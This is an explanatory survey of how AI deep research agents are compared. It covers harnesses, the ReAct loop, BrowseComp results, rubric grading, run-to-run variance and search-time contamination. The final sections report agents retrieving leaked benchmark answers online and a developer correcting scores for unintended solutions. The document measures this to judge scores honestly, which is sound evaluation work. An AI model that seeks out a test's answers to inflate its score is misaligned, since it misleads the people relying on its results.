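# Comparing deep research systems: how AI agents that search and write reports are measured against one another

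## What a deep research system consists of, and what a comparison can hold fixed

A deep research system is an AI agent that searches the web or a document collection in many steps, reads what it finds, and writes an answer or a report with sources. It consists of a large language model, which generates text, and software that runs the searches, fetches the pages and feeds their text to the model. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all sell products called Deep Research. Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch and the academic system DR Tulu are open counterparts, whose models anyone can download and run.

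People compare deep research systems for different reasons. A company training a model wants to know whether the model has improved, a researcher wants to know what caused an improvement, and a buyer wants the best answers for the money. All of them tend to look at a percentage score on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), and the meaning of that score depends on which parts the test kept the same across systems.

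### One request, from plan to report

A user might ask a deep research system which European cities have moved their bus fleets to battery power and what each bus cost. *Deep Research*, a survey of the field by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), divides the work of answering such a request into planning, question developing, web exploration and report generation.

The plan splits the request into two sub-goals, listing the cities and then finding a purchase contract for each. For the first sub-goal, the system writes a search query, perhaps "battery electric share of city bus fleets", and a search engine returns a ranked list of web addresses with short extracts. The system then opens some of those pages. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats these as two operations, search and visit, because a list of extracts and a full page give the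 model very different amounts of information. Suppose one page, a transit agency's annual report, gives the number of buses and the manufacturer but no price. The next query then combines the manufacturer's name with "contract value". After more rounds like this, the system stops searching, selects what to keep, and writes a report that links its claims to their source pages.

Each query therefore depends on what earlier queries turned up. If two systems, or two runs of the same system, open different pages in the first minute, they may be researching different cities ten minutes later.

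### The ReAct loop

The harness is the software around the model. It consists of the instructions, the tools, the loop that calls them, the handling of memory, and the limits. Many harnesses, including most of those researchers build to compare models, use a loop called ReAct, which Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) introduced. The model writes a thought and then an action. The harness carries out the action and adds the result, called an observation, to the text the model reads on its next turn. A thought affects nothing outside that text. The loop ends when the model issues a "finish" action with its answer.

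*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates the loop with the question of who was US president when the iPhone came out. The model's first thought is that it needs the release date, and its first action is to search for it. The observation is June 29, 2007. The second thought is that it needs to know who was president in June 2007. A lookup returns George W. Bush's terms of office, and the model answers with his name. The run is the sequence t₁, a₁, o₁, t₂, a₂, o₂ and so on, where t is a thought, a is an action and o is an observation.

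The original ReAct experiments showed how much the tools affect the result. Yao and colleagues gave PaLM-540B, a Google model, a deliberately weak Wikipedia tool whose search returned only the first five sentences of an article. On FEVER, a test of checking claims, ReAct reached 60.9% accuracy, compared with 56.3% for reasoning without search and 58.9% for searching without written thoughts. On HotpotQA, whose questions need two or more Wikipedia passages, reasoning without search scored slightly higher than ReAct, 29.4% to 27.4%. In a sample of ReAct's HotpotQA failures, 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful, so its score partly reflected the Wikipedia tool.

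ReAct suits comparisons because it involves few design decisions and works with any model that can write a tool call. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) uses it this way, listing models such as Kimi-K2, Claude 4 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 as ReAct agents, separately from finished products such as OpenAI's and Google's Deep Research.

### The parts that can differ

Two systems can differ in their model, harness, retriever, documents, budget, and run date. Definitions of "harness" vary slightly. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* reserves the word for the code that makes the agent run, and uses "scaffolding" for the instructions, tools, and formats that the model works from. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms, and adds that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating a harness and a model working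 together. The broad sense is more useful for comparing systems, because switching products changes the code and the instructions at once.

The retriever takes a query and returns ranked documents. It may search the live web, as it stands on the day of the test, or a fixed corpus, a stored set of documents that stays the same for every system and every run. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, object that tests on the live web measure the quality of the agent and its retriever together, and that nobody can separate the two afterwards.

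Systems whose scores appear in the same table can have very different budgets. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) found that on a benchmark of scientific literature questions, Tongyi DeepResearch averaged 23.0 tool calls per question and their own system, DR Tulu, averaged 4.3. OpenAI's Deep Research cost about $1.80 per question, while GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, cost $0.29 with its built-in search. The team also capped DR Tulu's tool calls at various levels from 1 to 15, and its scores mostly levelled off at around five. A shared cap of ten calls would hardly affect DR Tulu but would stop Tongyi DeepResearch less than halfway through a typical question.

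The date matters because search engines change. When Shao and colleagues sent 100 queries to Google twice, a short time apart, an average of 7.67 of the top ten results appeared both times. With a week between the two searches, the average fell to 6.01. But some components matter little. When the same team replaced the tool that DR Tulu uses to read web pages, no benchmark score moved by more than about a point.

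### Three kinds of test

A model-only evaluation takes the search away and asks what the model can do by itself. It answers a model developer's question: has training put more knowledge or better reasoning into the model? It is a poor guide to research ability, as Wang and colleagues' results on medical questions suggest. With web search switched off, Tongyi DeepResearch scored 89.0% on the benchmark MedQA, and search raised that only to 91.3%. On the harder MedXpertQA the same change took it from 28.5% to 40.6%. A developer who looked only at MedQA might conclude that search hardly matters. (Some of the gain from search came from pages that contained the test answers, a problem with a section of its own below.)

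A fixed-harness evaluation runs different models in the same harness, with the same tools and limits, so that researchers can measure the effect of changing only the model. Some publications also call this kind of test "model-only", which can be confusing because the score still depends on the harness the researchers chose.

A full-system evaluation tests each product as its maker delivers it, with its own model, harness and search. This suits buyers because the results are closest to what they will get, but it is the least useful kind of comparison for explaining why one product beat another. The results can also go out of date, because the maker can change the model, the instructions or the search engine without telling anyone, and a team that repeats the test later may be testing a different product.

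GPT-5's score can depend heavily on the system it runs in. Across four benchmarks of long answers, it averaged 51.3 in DR Tulu's harness and 65.8 with OpenAI's own search. The two setups scored almost the same on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 report-writing tasks (50.3 and 50.7), but far apart on the medical benchmark HealthBench (31.1 and 59.5). These figures are rough, since Shao and colleagues took existing leaderboard results for the OpenAI version where they could, and some of those came from samples of 100 questions. Even so, a GPT-5 score is ambiguous without the name of the setup.

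### When the ranking reverses

It might seem that a fixed harness settles which model is better. An invented example shows why it does not. Suppose that two models each answer the same questions in two harnesses, with these percentages correct:

| | Harness X | Harness Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 55 |
| Model B | 50 | 65 |

A researcher who chose harness X would report that A leads by ten points, while one who chose Y would report that B leads by ten. Both reports are correct, and both tests are fair in the ordinary sense, since both models had the same tools. Averaging across the two harnesses doesn't separate the models, because each averages 57.5. Neither harness is better for both models, since switching from X to Y adds fifteen points to B's score and takes five away from A's. Which model scores higher depends on the harness, so a claim about the models alone is incomplete.

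Suppose one company sells model A in harness X, which scores 60, and another sells model B in harness Y, which scores 65. Other things being equal, a buyer should choose the second product. But the buyer would be wrong to conclude that B is the stronger model, and a developer who put B into harness X would get a lower score than expected.

Changing the harness can nearly erase the gap between two models. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested coding agents, which run in loops much like those of research agents, on 500 software repair tasks. In their own minimal harness, the model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks and DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4%. In R2E-Gym, the harness in which DeepSWE-preview was trained, they solved 34.9% and 34.4%. Devstral-2's lead fell from 32 points to half a point, which is well within the noise.

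### Short answers, long reports and who grades them

Tests of deep research systems are of two kinds. In one, every question has a short answer that a grader can check, such as a name, a date or a number. The best-known example is BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to verify. In the other, the system writes a report of perhaps several thousand words. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ResearchRubrics* that reports are hard to grade because they are long and varied.

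Both families usually rely on an LLM judge, a language model that does the grading. For short answers, the judge checks whether the system's answer means the same as the correct one, so "29 June 2007" matches "June 29, 2007". A report has no single correct text, so the judge often grades it against a rubric, a list of specific requirements written for that task. For research agents, Anthropic recommends combining checks of whether the sources support the claims, whether the report covers the key facts, and whether the sources are authoritative. It also recommends regularly comparing the judge's grades with those of human experts.

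Shao and colleagues give a typical scoring formula. Each rubric item k has a weight w, and the judge returns 0, 0.5 or 1 for how well the report meets it. The score is

S = Σ wₖ · judgeₖ / Σ (positive wₖ).

Suppose the rubric for the bus report rewards three things: naming at least three cities (weight 3), giving a sourced price per bus (weight 2) and giving the year of each purchase (weight 1). It also penalises counting hybrid buses as electric (weight −2). A report that names the cities, gives prices for only some of the buses, leaves out the years and counts hybrids earns 3 + 1 + 0 − 2 = 2 out of a possible 6, or 0.33. Without the hybrid mistake, it would have earned 0.67. Whoever writes the rubric decides how large that penalty is. Scores can fall below zero. One open system in the DR Tulu comparison got −13.0 on HealthBench, which penalises harmful statements.

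LLM judges give largely consistent scores when they grade the same outputs more than once. When Shao and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the same outputs twice, the totals differed by 1.3 points on a short-answer test and by about a quarter of a point or less on two long-answer tests. The section on DeepResearch Bench covers whether LLM judges agree with people about reports.

### How far a score moves by chance

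A benchmark is a sample of the questions that someone might have asked. If a system gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error of that share is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For a score of 50% (p = 0.5) on 100 questions, the standard error is √(0.25/100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. On BrowseComp's 1,266 questions, it is 1.4 points. The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so it runs from roughly 40% to 60% on the smaller test and from 47% to 53% on BrowseComp. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) set out these statistical methods for language model tests, and *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) applied them to agents.

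When two systems answer the same questions, only the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend McNemar's test, which uses just those questions. In the earlier example, models A and B got 60 and 50 out of 100 questions right in harness X. If A alone was right on 20 questions and B alone on 10, the test statistic is (|20 − 10| − 1)²/30 = 2.7, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level, so A's ten-point lead could be luck.

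Variation between runs is something else. The standard error above allows for the chance that other questions would have given another result. But a system can also score differently on the very same questions when someone runs it again, because the model samples its words at random and the search results shift. Mustahsan and colleagues write the variance of an average score, over n questions with T runs each, as

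σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT),

where σ_b² is the variance between questions, some being harder than others, and σ_w² is the variance between runs on one question. Repeating the test shrinks only the second term. A hundred runs of a 100-question benchmark would pin down the score on those 100 questions very precisely and leave the doubt about other questions where it was.

Bjarnason and colleagues measured run-to-run variation by doing ten identical runs for each combination of model, harness and settings. The gap between the best and worst runs was between 2.2 and 6.0 points. It persisted when they set the sampling temperature to zero, which in theory removes the randomness from the model's choice of words. For DeepSWE-preview in the minimal harness, the standard deviation between runs was 1.0 point, while the formula for sampling error gives 2.1 points at that score on 500 tasks. A paper that reports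 only the spread between its runs can therefore understate the uncertainty in its result.

Deep research agents often give different answers when run again on the same question. Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents*, ran a ReAct agent ten times on each of 20 questions and found a 62% chance that two runs of the same question would give different answers. Shao and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 twice on 300 easier questions, and 29.3% of the final answers changed. The total score varies much less, because changes from wrong to right offset changes from right to wrong, and many answers change from one wrong answer to another. The score can still vary a lot on a small test. *AgentSWE* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 10.4 between the scores from four evaluations of one unchanged agent on BrowseComp tasks.

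Much of the instability enters early in a run. In a separate experiment, Zhai and colleagues allowed randomness at only one step at a time. At a moderate temperature, two runs disagreed about 51% of the time with randomness at the first step and 32% with randomness at the third. An agent's consistency also depends partly on its harness. The team made the model write its notes and reasoning in a fixed format and, in the early steps, kept only the search queries that repeated samples agreed on. The chance of disagreement fell from 62% to 38%, and accuracy rose from 24% to 36%.

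Reports vary even more. In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) gave Google's deep research agent the same cybersecurity prompt ten times. They measured the overlap between two reports as the number of items they share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The median overlap was 0.12 for names of organisations, products, attackers and the like, and just over 0.01 for cited web addresses, although a typical report cited 79 addresses. The study tested only one prompt on one product, and different pages may support the same claim. Because the product is closed, Pykälä and Kaski could not tell how much of the variation came from the search and how much from the writing. Zhai and colleagues found the opposite, that citations varied less than findings, but they used a search service designed to return the same results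 for the same query, and their questions had short answers. The live web probably accounts for part of the difference.

Evaluators with a limited number of attempts have to choose between more questions and more runs per question. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that, if question difficulty varies about five times as much as the runs do, using 400 attempts for 100 questions with four runs each gives a standard error 68% lower than ten questions with forty runs each. Adding runs is better only when there are no more questions to add. The Tongyi report uses the average of three runs on every benchmark as its main figure. It also gives the best of the three runs, which is not comparable with another system's average.

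## BrowseComp: short answers from the live web, with scores reported by each developer

Every system tested on BrowseComp gets the same 1,266 questions, but very little else about the test is standardized. Systems search the live web with whatever tools their developers provide, and the developers usually run the test and publish the scores themselves. OpenAI released the benchmark in April 2025, when its best system got about half the questions right. By September 2026, several systems had scored above 90%.

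### Questions written backwards

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) had human writers start from the answer when writing questions for *BrowseComp*. Each writer picked a person, event or document and collected several facts about it, each also true of many other things. The question asks for the one thing that fits all the facts.

One of OpenAI's published sample questions asks which teams played in a football match between 1990 and 1994 that had a Brazilian referee. Each team received two yellow cards, and only one of the four came in the first half. One of the four substitutions was for an injury in the first 25 minutes. The answer is Ireland v Romania, at the 1990 World Cup.

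Typing those facts into a search engine is unlikely to find the match, because match reports aren't written in those words. The slow method is to list the matches Brazilian referees officiated over five years and open the reports one by one. A better method is to guess that the match was part of a big tournament, since records of bookings and substitutions from that time are most complete for those. The two World Cups in the period had only 104 matches between them. Checking a proposed answer is far easier, because one full match report gives the referee, the cards and the substitutions.

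The question's writer knows that Ireland v Romania fits but can't be certain that no other match does, so a system could give a valid answer and be marked wrong. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

To show that each question was hard, the writers also had to check that OpenAI's models of the time, including an early version of deep research, could not answer it, and that five simple Google searches did not bring up the answer on the first page of results. They aimed for questions that another person could not solve in ten minutes.

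The LLM judge gives no partial credit, and the score is the percentage of questions marked right, so one question is worth about 0.08 percentage points. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that real users ask ambiguous questions and often want long answers, and that BrowseComp tests neither.

### Results at launch

To see how hard the questions were for people, OpenAI asked the question writers to attempt one another's without AI help. They could give up on a question after two hours, and they gave up on 70.8% of the 1,255 they tried. Of the answers they gave, 86.4% matched the reference answer, so they solved about a quarter of the questions.

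GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model at the time, scored 0.6% without browsing and 1.9% with it. The reasoning model o1 scored 9.9% without browsing, and OpenAI's deep research scored 51.5%. GPT-4o's scores are low partly because the question writers had discarded questions it could answer. Still, giving GPT-4o a browser helped much less than switching to a model that reasons at length. These figures don't show how much of deep research's lead came from its model and how much from its search, and OpenAI had also trained it on data meant to teach this kind of task.

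Scores rose quickly. Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp*, a list of results from November 2025, shows GPT-5 at 54.9% and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent at 68.9%. The Chinese open-weight models GLM-4.6, MiniMax-M2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored between 40% and 45%.

### One model with two scores

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, gives more detail about the model's BrowseComp runs than most developers provide. The model has two scores, one for a single agent and one for several agents working together. Anthropic lowered both slightly after publication because it found that a few answers had come from unintended solutions, which the next section covers. The table gives the corrected scores.

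| | One agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 83.73% (1,060 right) | 86.57% (1,096 right) |
| Who searches | The agent itself | Subagents, which an orchestrator creates and directs |
| Tools | Web search, web fetch, programmatic tool calling | The same for subagents; the orchestrator can only create subagents |
| Compaction | At 50,000 tokens | At 50,000 tokens, for the orchestrator |
| Token limit | 10 million in total | 1 million for the orchestrator; a 200,000-token context for each subagent |
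| Effort setting | Maximum | Maximum |

Tokens are the word fragments in which models read and write. Programmatic tool calling means that the model writes code that runs the searches, so it can send many queries and filter the results in one step. With compaction, the model summarises its work when the text gets too long and carries on from the summary. (The section on CORE looks at how much such memory handling matters.)

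The token limit has a large effect on hard questions. Most runs stopped well short of it, but Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy rose meaningfully as the limit went from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Claude Opus 4.5 also gained from a higher limit, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not. The gap between Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 would therefore be smaller at 1 million tokens than at 10 million, and neither limit is obviously correct.

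Anthropic also switched off Opus 4.6's extended thinking because the model scored higher on BrowseComp without it. This is a sensible way to show what the model can do, but it means Anthropic chose the setting based on scores from the test itself.

Even in this description, Anthropic does not name the search engine behind the web search tool or the model that graded the answers. It published the list of websites it blocked for another benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, but not the list for BrowseComp. It also does not say how many subagents took part in the run with several agents or how many tokens they used in total.

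The two scores differ by 36 questions. By McNemar's test, described in the previous section, that difference is significant at the 5% level if the two setups disagreed on fewer than about 320 questions. They could have disagreed on at most 376, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But Anthropic corrected the two scores differently. It reran the suspect questions for the team but marked them wrong for the single agent. Marking them wrong for both would shrink the gap from 2.8 points to 2.2.

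The cause of the remaining gap is unclear. Splitting a question among several agents may be a better way to search, or the team may just have used more tokens.

In a later test, reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, a team of ten agents scored 93.6%, 3.1 points above the best single agent. Every agent had the same tools and up to 1 million tokens, so the team had the same total limit as one agent with 10 million. Anthropic estimates that the team finished 5.9 times faster than the 10-million-token agent. However, cost rose with the number of agents, so extra spending may still explain part of the gain. These runs used a pre-release configuration without the usual safety classifiers, and Anthropic recommends using the scores only to compare harnesses.

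The two Claude systems labeled "multi-agent" also worked differently. Opus 4.6's orchestrator could not search itself, while Opus 5's ten agents all saw the full question, could all search, and sent one another messages. The seven-point rise from 86.6% to 93.6% therefore reflects a new harness as well as a new model.

### Scores from 2026

The table below lists each score with its configuration. The scores for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September launch announcement, which also lists Opus 5 at 90.8%. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives the same score for Opus 5. Several other rows rely on R&D World (2026), Steel.dev's *BrowseComp* and LLM Reference, which collect developers' results. The "not given" column lists details missing from the cited source, though the developer may have disclosed them elsewhere.

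| Model | Score | Configuration given | Not given | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | Best result at any effort level; OpenAI's research environment or API | Search tool, token limit, blocked sites | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.8%; ten agents 93.6% (pre-release) | Web search, web fetch, code; compaction at 200,000 tokens; budgets of 1 to 10 million tokens; Claude Opus 4.7 as grader; list of blocked sites | Search engine | Anthropic, OpenAI |
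| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% | As for GPT-6 Astra | As for GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0%; several agents 93.3% | Single or multi-agent | Tools, limits | R&D World |
| Ornith-1.5-397B (DeepReinforce) | 86.6% | None | Entire harness | LLM Reference |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.9% | Search, Python, browsing | Token limit, blocked sites | Steel.dev |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.4% | Effort level "xhigh" | Search tool, token limit | Steel.dev |
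| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3%; several agents 88.5% | Web search, web fetch, code; maximum effort; compaction | Search engine, token limit | Steel.dev |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.7%; several agents 86.6% | See the table above | Search engine, grader, blocked sites | Anthropic |

Steel.dev ranks Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, one place above Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Kimi's score is at least 85.9%. A year earlier, the best Chinese model on Wizwand's list scored 45%.

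Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer models than these. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the release of those two models on November 9, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes a successor to GPT-6 Astra. The Google model listed here is older still. OpenAI's September table includes the more recent Gemini 3.8 Flash but has no BrowseComp score for it.

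### Which gaps belong to the models

The safest comparisons are between models from one developer run in the same setup. When Anthropic compared Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 at the same average number of tokens, Opus 4.6 scored 20 points higher. Differences in harness or token use are unlikely to explain a gap that large, and most of it almost certainly comes from the model itself.

A newer model can also do worse. All Things How lists Opus 4.7 at 79.3% and Opus 4.6 at 83.7%, both with a 10-million-token budget. The difference is about 56 questions, too many to attribute to chance. The model itself is probably the cause, especially as Opus 4.7 also did much worse on tests of finding information in very long texts. However, other settings may have differed, and Anthropic had picked the thinking setting that suited Opus 4.6.

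Comparisons between companies are much weaker. GPT-6 Astra leads Opus 5 by 0.7 points, or about nine questions. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.1 points, so the lead could easily be luck. Even a larger sample would not settle which model is better, because each company used its own harness. Astra's 1.1-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol could also be luck, although those two models at least come from the same developer.

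OpenAI reports each model's highest score at any effort level, which can also inflate its figures. Suppose a model had five equally good effort levels, and scores at each level varied between runs with a standard deviation of half a point. The best of the five scores would on average be about 0.6 points too high. The effect is smaller when effort levels differ in quality, as real ones do, but 0.6 points is nearly all of Astra's lead over Opus 5.

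Two rows can differ even when the model is the same. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share their weights, but according to R&D World, Fable switches to Opus 4.8 when a safety classifier is triggered. Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, while OpenAI lists Fable 5 at 87.4%. The switches may have lowered Fable's score slightly, or the difference may be noise.

Public leaderboards make such problems harder to spot. A later Steel.dev list gives GPT-5.6 Sol 92.2% and ranks it above GPT-6 Astra, whereas OpenAI's table has Sol at 90.4% and Astra ahead. The 92.2% may belong to Ultra, a multi-agent version of Sol that LLM Reference lists in a separate row. If so, Steel.dev's list compares a team of agents with a single agent, although it is presented as a ranking of models. LLM Reference also mixes different kinds of system, listing Google's Deep Research Max, a finished product, among plain models.

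### Should developers report their own scores?

One advantage of developer-reported scores is that they show each system near its best. A developer knows which tools and memory settings suit its model, while an outside team may underestimate the model by running it in a harness that suits it poorly. In the previous section's coding results, for example, Devstral-2 lost almost 30 points in another model's harness. For readers who want to know whether an AI system can answer a certain kind of question at all, the score from the best known setup is the most relevant.

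But the systems tested may perform better than any version a customer can use. OpenAI warns that its research environment can produce slightly different output from ChatGPT, because the instructions and tools differ. Anthropic ran some of its Opus 5 tests with an unreleased effort setting. The token limits are also high. All Things How reports that Opus 4.7's list price is $5 per million input tokens, so a question that used all 10 million tokens as input would cost $50 before any discount for cached text.

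The main objection, which applies to any full-system evaluation, is that a lead could come from the model, the search engine, the number of agents, the token limit or the list of blocked sites. Disclosing the setup makes a test easier to repeat but doesn't separate these causes.

Separating them takes a test that changes one part at a time. OpenRouter, which sells access to many developers' models, ran four models with four search providers and limits of 1, 5 and 25 search turns. Its best combination in August 2026 was Opus 5 with Perplexity's search and a limit of 25 turns, which scored 89.0%. That is within two points of the 90.8% reported for Opus 5, which suggests that the high score does not depend on a special feature of Anthropic's harness. OpenRouter's 95% range runs from 86.2% to 91.3%, about as wide as expected from 600 questions, so the test can't distinguish Opus 5 from most of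 its close rivals. The web can also change between runs, which is why Chen and colleagues built BrowseComp-Plus around a fixed corpus.

### Whether BrowseComp still separates the leaders

BrowseComp mostly does not separate the strongest single agents. GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are within 1.1 points of one another, while using several agents adds between 2.8 and 5.3 points to the Claude models in the table. The choice of harness now matters more than the choice among those three models. Scores also have little room to rise, since Astra missed only about 108 questions, and an unknown number of those may have faulty or ambiguous reference answers.

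BrowseComp scores still separate strong systems from weaker ones. Opus 5 scores 6.5 points higher than Opus 4.8, from the same developer, and both score far higher than anything available in 2025. The benchmark may also remain useful for comparing costs. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic plots accuracy against average cost per question and reports that Opus 5 is more accurate than every other Claude model at a given cost. Two systems that both score 90% can differ greatly in cost, which a table of top scores doesn't show.

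## Search-time contamination: when agents find the test's answers online

A deep research system that searches the live web may come across the test it is taking. Researchers publish benchmarks for others to use, and people copy the questions and answers to data repositories, exam-preparation sites and forums. If a system opens one of those copies during the test, it can repeat the answer and get full marks.

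*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) named the problem and defined it as an agent retrieving clues to an answer from material derived from the test itself. An encyclopedia article that happens to contain the answer doesn't count, because finding such pages is the agent's job. Unlike the older problem of test questions in training data, search-time contamination can affect a benchmark released after the model's training ended.

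### Copies on Hugging Face

Han and colleagues checked whether agents retrieved copies of the benchmarks from Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets and models. In May and June 2025 they ran three Perplexity agents on three benchmarks and recorded every web address the agents retrieved. They counted a question as contaminated if any address retrieved for it contained both "huggingface" and the benchmark's name. On Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, about 3.4% of questions were contaminated for each agent. The rate was about 1% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and between 1.9% and 4.2% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

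On HLE, Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research scored about 20 points higher on the contaminated questions than on the rest. Those questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and had the agents answer the same questions again. Accuracy fell by about 15 points. Blocking Hugging Face also lowered Sonar Deep Research's accuracy on the contaminated GPQA questions. That effect had not shown up in the comparison between groups, where the agents did no better on contaminated questions than on others.

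The amount that leaked pages add to a total score is

r(a₁ − a₀),

where r is the share of questions affected, a₁ is the accuracy on those questions with the leaked pages available, and a₀ is the accuracy on the same questions without them. For HLE, 3.4% of questions times 15 points gives about half a point. That is too little to matter in most comparisons, though the leaders on a benchmark can be closer together than that.

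Hugging Face is probably not the only source of leaks. When Han and colleagues limited the search to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on HLE and SimpleQA dropped. Copies and discussions of the tests on other sites could explain the drop. But the filter also removed newer pages that were legitimately useful, and it relied on dates that many pages lack.

### Three types of leakage

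Wang and colleagues object that checking for contamination by matching web addresses misses answers on other sites and can flag an agent that found a benchmark's repository but never saw the answers. They divide contamination into three types, each with its own detector.

| Type | What the agent retrieves | Detection method |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata leakage | Search results with an address that suggests a benchmark or a site hosting exam questions | Matching addresses against a list of patterns |
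| Question-context leakage | A page with the question's wording or its source passage, but no answer | The longest stretch of text shared with the question, divided by the question's length |
| Explicit answer leakage | A page with both the question and its correct answer | An LLM judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro |

The judge for explicit answers counts a page only if it repeats long passages of the question word for word and pairs them with the correct answer. If the question describes a 54-year-old patient and the page describes a similar case in a 60-year-old, the page doesn't count. Neither does a clinical guideline from which the agent could work out the answer.

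The address patterns are much looser. Besides the names of benchmarks and data repositories, they include ordinary words such as "quiz", "question" and "test", so a page about blood tests could match. Metadata leakage identified this way is therefore weak evidence that anything went wrong.

Wang and colleagues compared the explicit-answer detector with human labels on two of their question sets. On Medbullets, a set of practice questions for US medical exams, every leak the detector flagged was real (100% precision), and it found five of every six real leaks (83.3% recall). On MedQA, which uses questions from the US medical licensing exam, they checked only the flagged cases and found a precision of 94.85%. The precision figures are reassuring, but the recall figure is rough because the detector flagged only ten leaks in all of Medbullets. The estimate rests on at most a dozen real leaks,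 so the true recall could be anywhere from about 50% to 98%.

### Where one HLE score comes from

The main experiment used 6,803 medical and biological questions from six sets. Wang and colleagues chose Tongyi DeepResearch as the main agent because it is cheap and its traces show every query, page and intermediate step. One of the six sets, HLE-149, consists of 149 biology and chemistry questions from HLE that passed a check for errors and ambiguity.

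On HLE-149, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the general model from which Alibaba trained Tongyi DeepResearch, answered 19 of the 149 questions correctly (12.75%). Tongyi DeepResearch answered 23 correctly (15.44%) with search switched off and 37 (24.83%) with it on. Training for research therefore added four correct answers, which could easily be chance in so small a set, and search added another 14.

Leaked answers can explain only a small part of the search gain. The agent retrieved an explicit answer on three of the 149 questions and got all three right. Even if it would have missed all three without the leaks, leakage accounts for only three of the 14 extra correct answers, or 2.0 of the 9.4 percentage points gained. The detector may have missed a leak or two, especially from pages that paraphrase the question, but most of the gain probably came from ordinary research.

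Wang and colleagues nevertheless report that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on this set. That figure appears to be the difference between the agent's score of 24.83% on all questions and its 20.78% on questions without metadata leakage. The agent scored 29.2% on the 72 questions with metadata leakage, 8.4 points more than on the others, but only three of the 72 had a leaked answer. It still scored 26.1% on the remaining 69, so more than half of the gap has some other cause. That cause may be chance, since the standard error of the gap is about seven points.

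### What leaked answers add to a score

Another way to estimate the inflation is to leave out the questions whose answers leaked and see how far the score falls. The table shows this calculation using Wang and colleagues' counts for Tongyi DeepResearch.

| Question set | Questions with a leaked answer | Correct among those | Score on all questions | Score without those questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
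| MedQA | 34 of 1,273 | 33 | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| MMLU (medical) | 42 of 544 | 41 | 94.9% | 94.6% |
| MedMCQA | 507 of 2,089 | 481 | 87.3% | 84.9% |
| MedXpertQA | 23 of 2,450 | 17 | 40.6% | 40.3% |
| HLE-149 | 3 of 149 | 3 | 24.8% | 23.3% |
| Medbullets | 9 of 298 | 8 | 76.2% | 75.8% |

By this measure, leaked answers added between 0.2 and 2.4 points. The effect was largest on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams that many exam-preparation sites reprint. The agent found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions.

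When the agent found an answer online, it got the question right 94% of the time (583 of 618 questions across the six sets). Its accuracy was lower on MedXpertQA, whose questions have ten options, at 74% (17 of 23).

Finding a question online without its answer didn't consistently improve the agent's accuracy. The agent got 11 of 16 such questions right on MedQA and 71 of 115 on MedMCQA, well below its averages on both sets, and none of three on HLE-149. Metadata leakage alone didn't reliably help either, and on MedQA and MedMCQA the agent did worse on questions with it than on those without.

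### Are the compared questions equally hard?

Wang and colleagues assume that the groups they compare contain equally difficult questions, so that leakage explains any difference in accuracy. This assumption is doubtful because an agent searches longer when it is struggling, and every extra search is another chance to reach a suspicious address. Hard questions would then be more common in the flagged group and lower its score.

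The 4% on HLE-149 is the full score minus the score on unflagged questions. The same subtraction gives −2.9 points on MedMCQA, the set where the most answers leaked. Harder flagged questions are a far more likely explanation for this negative result than contamination lowering the score.

The bias could also run the other way. Websites copy well-known exam questions most, and a model may already know the answers to those. The estimates in the table above have the same weakness, because leaving out the leaked questions shows the effect of the leak only if those questions were about as hard as the rest.

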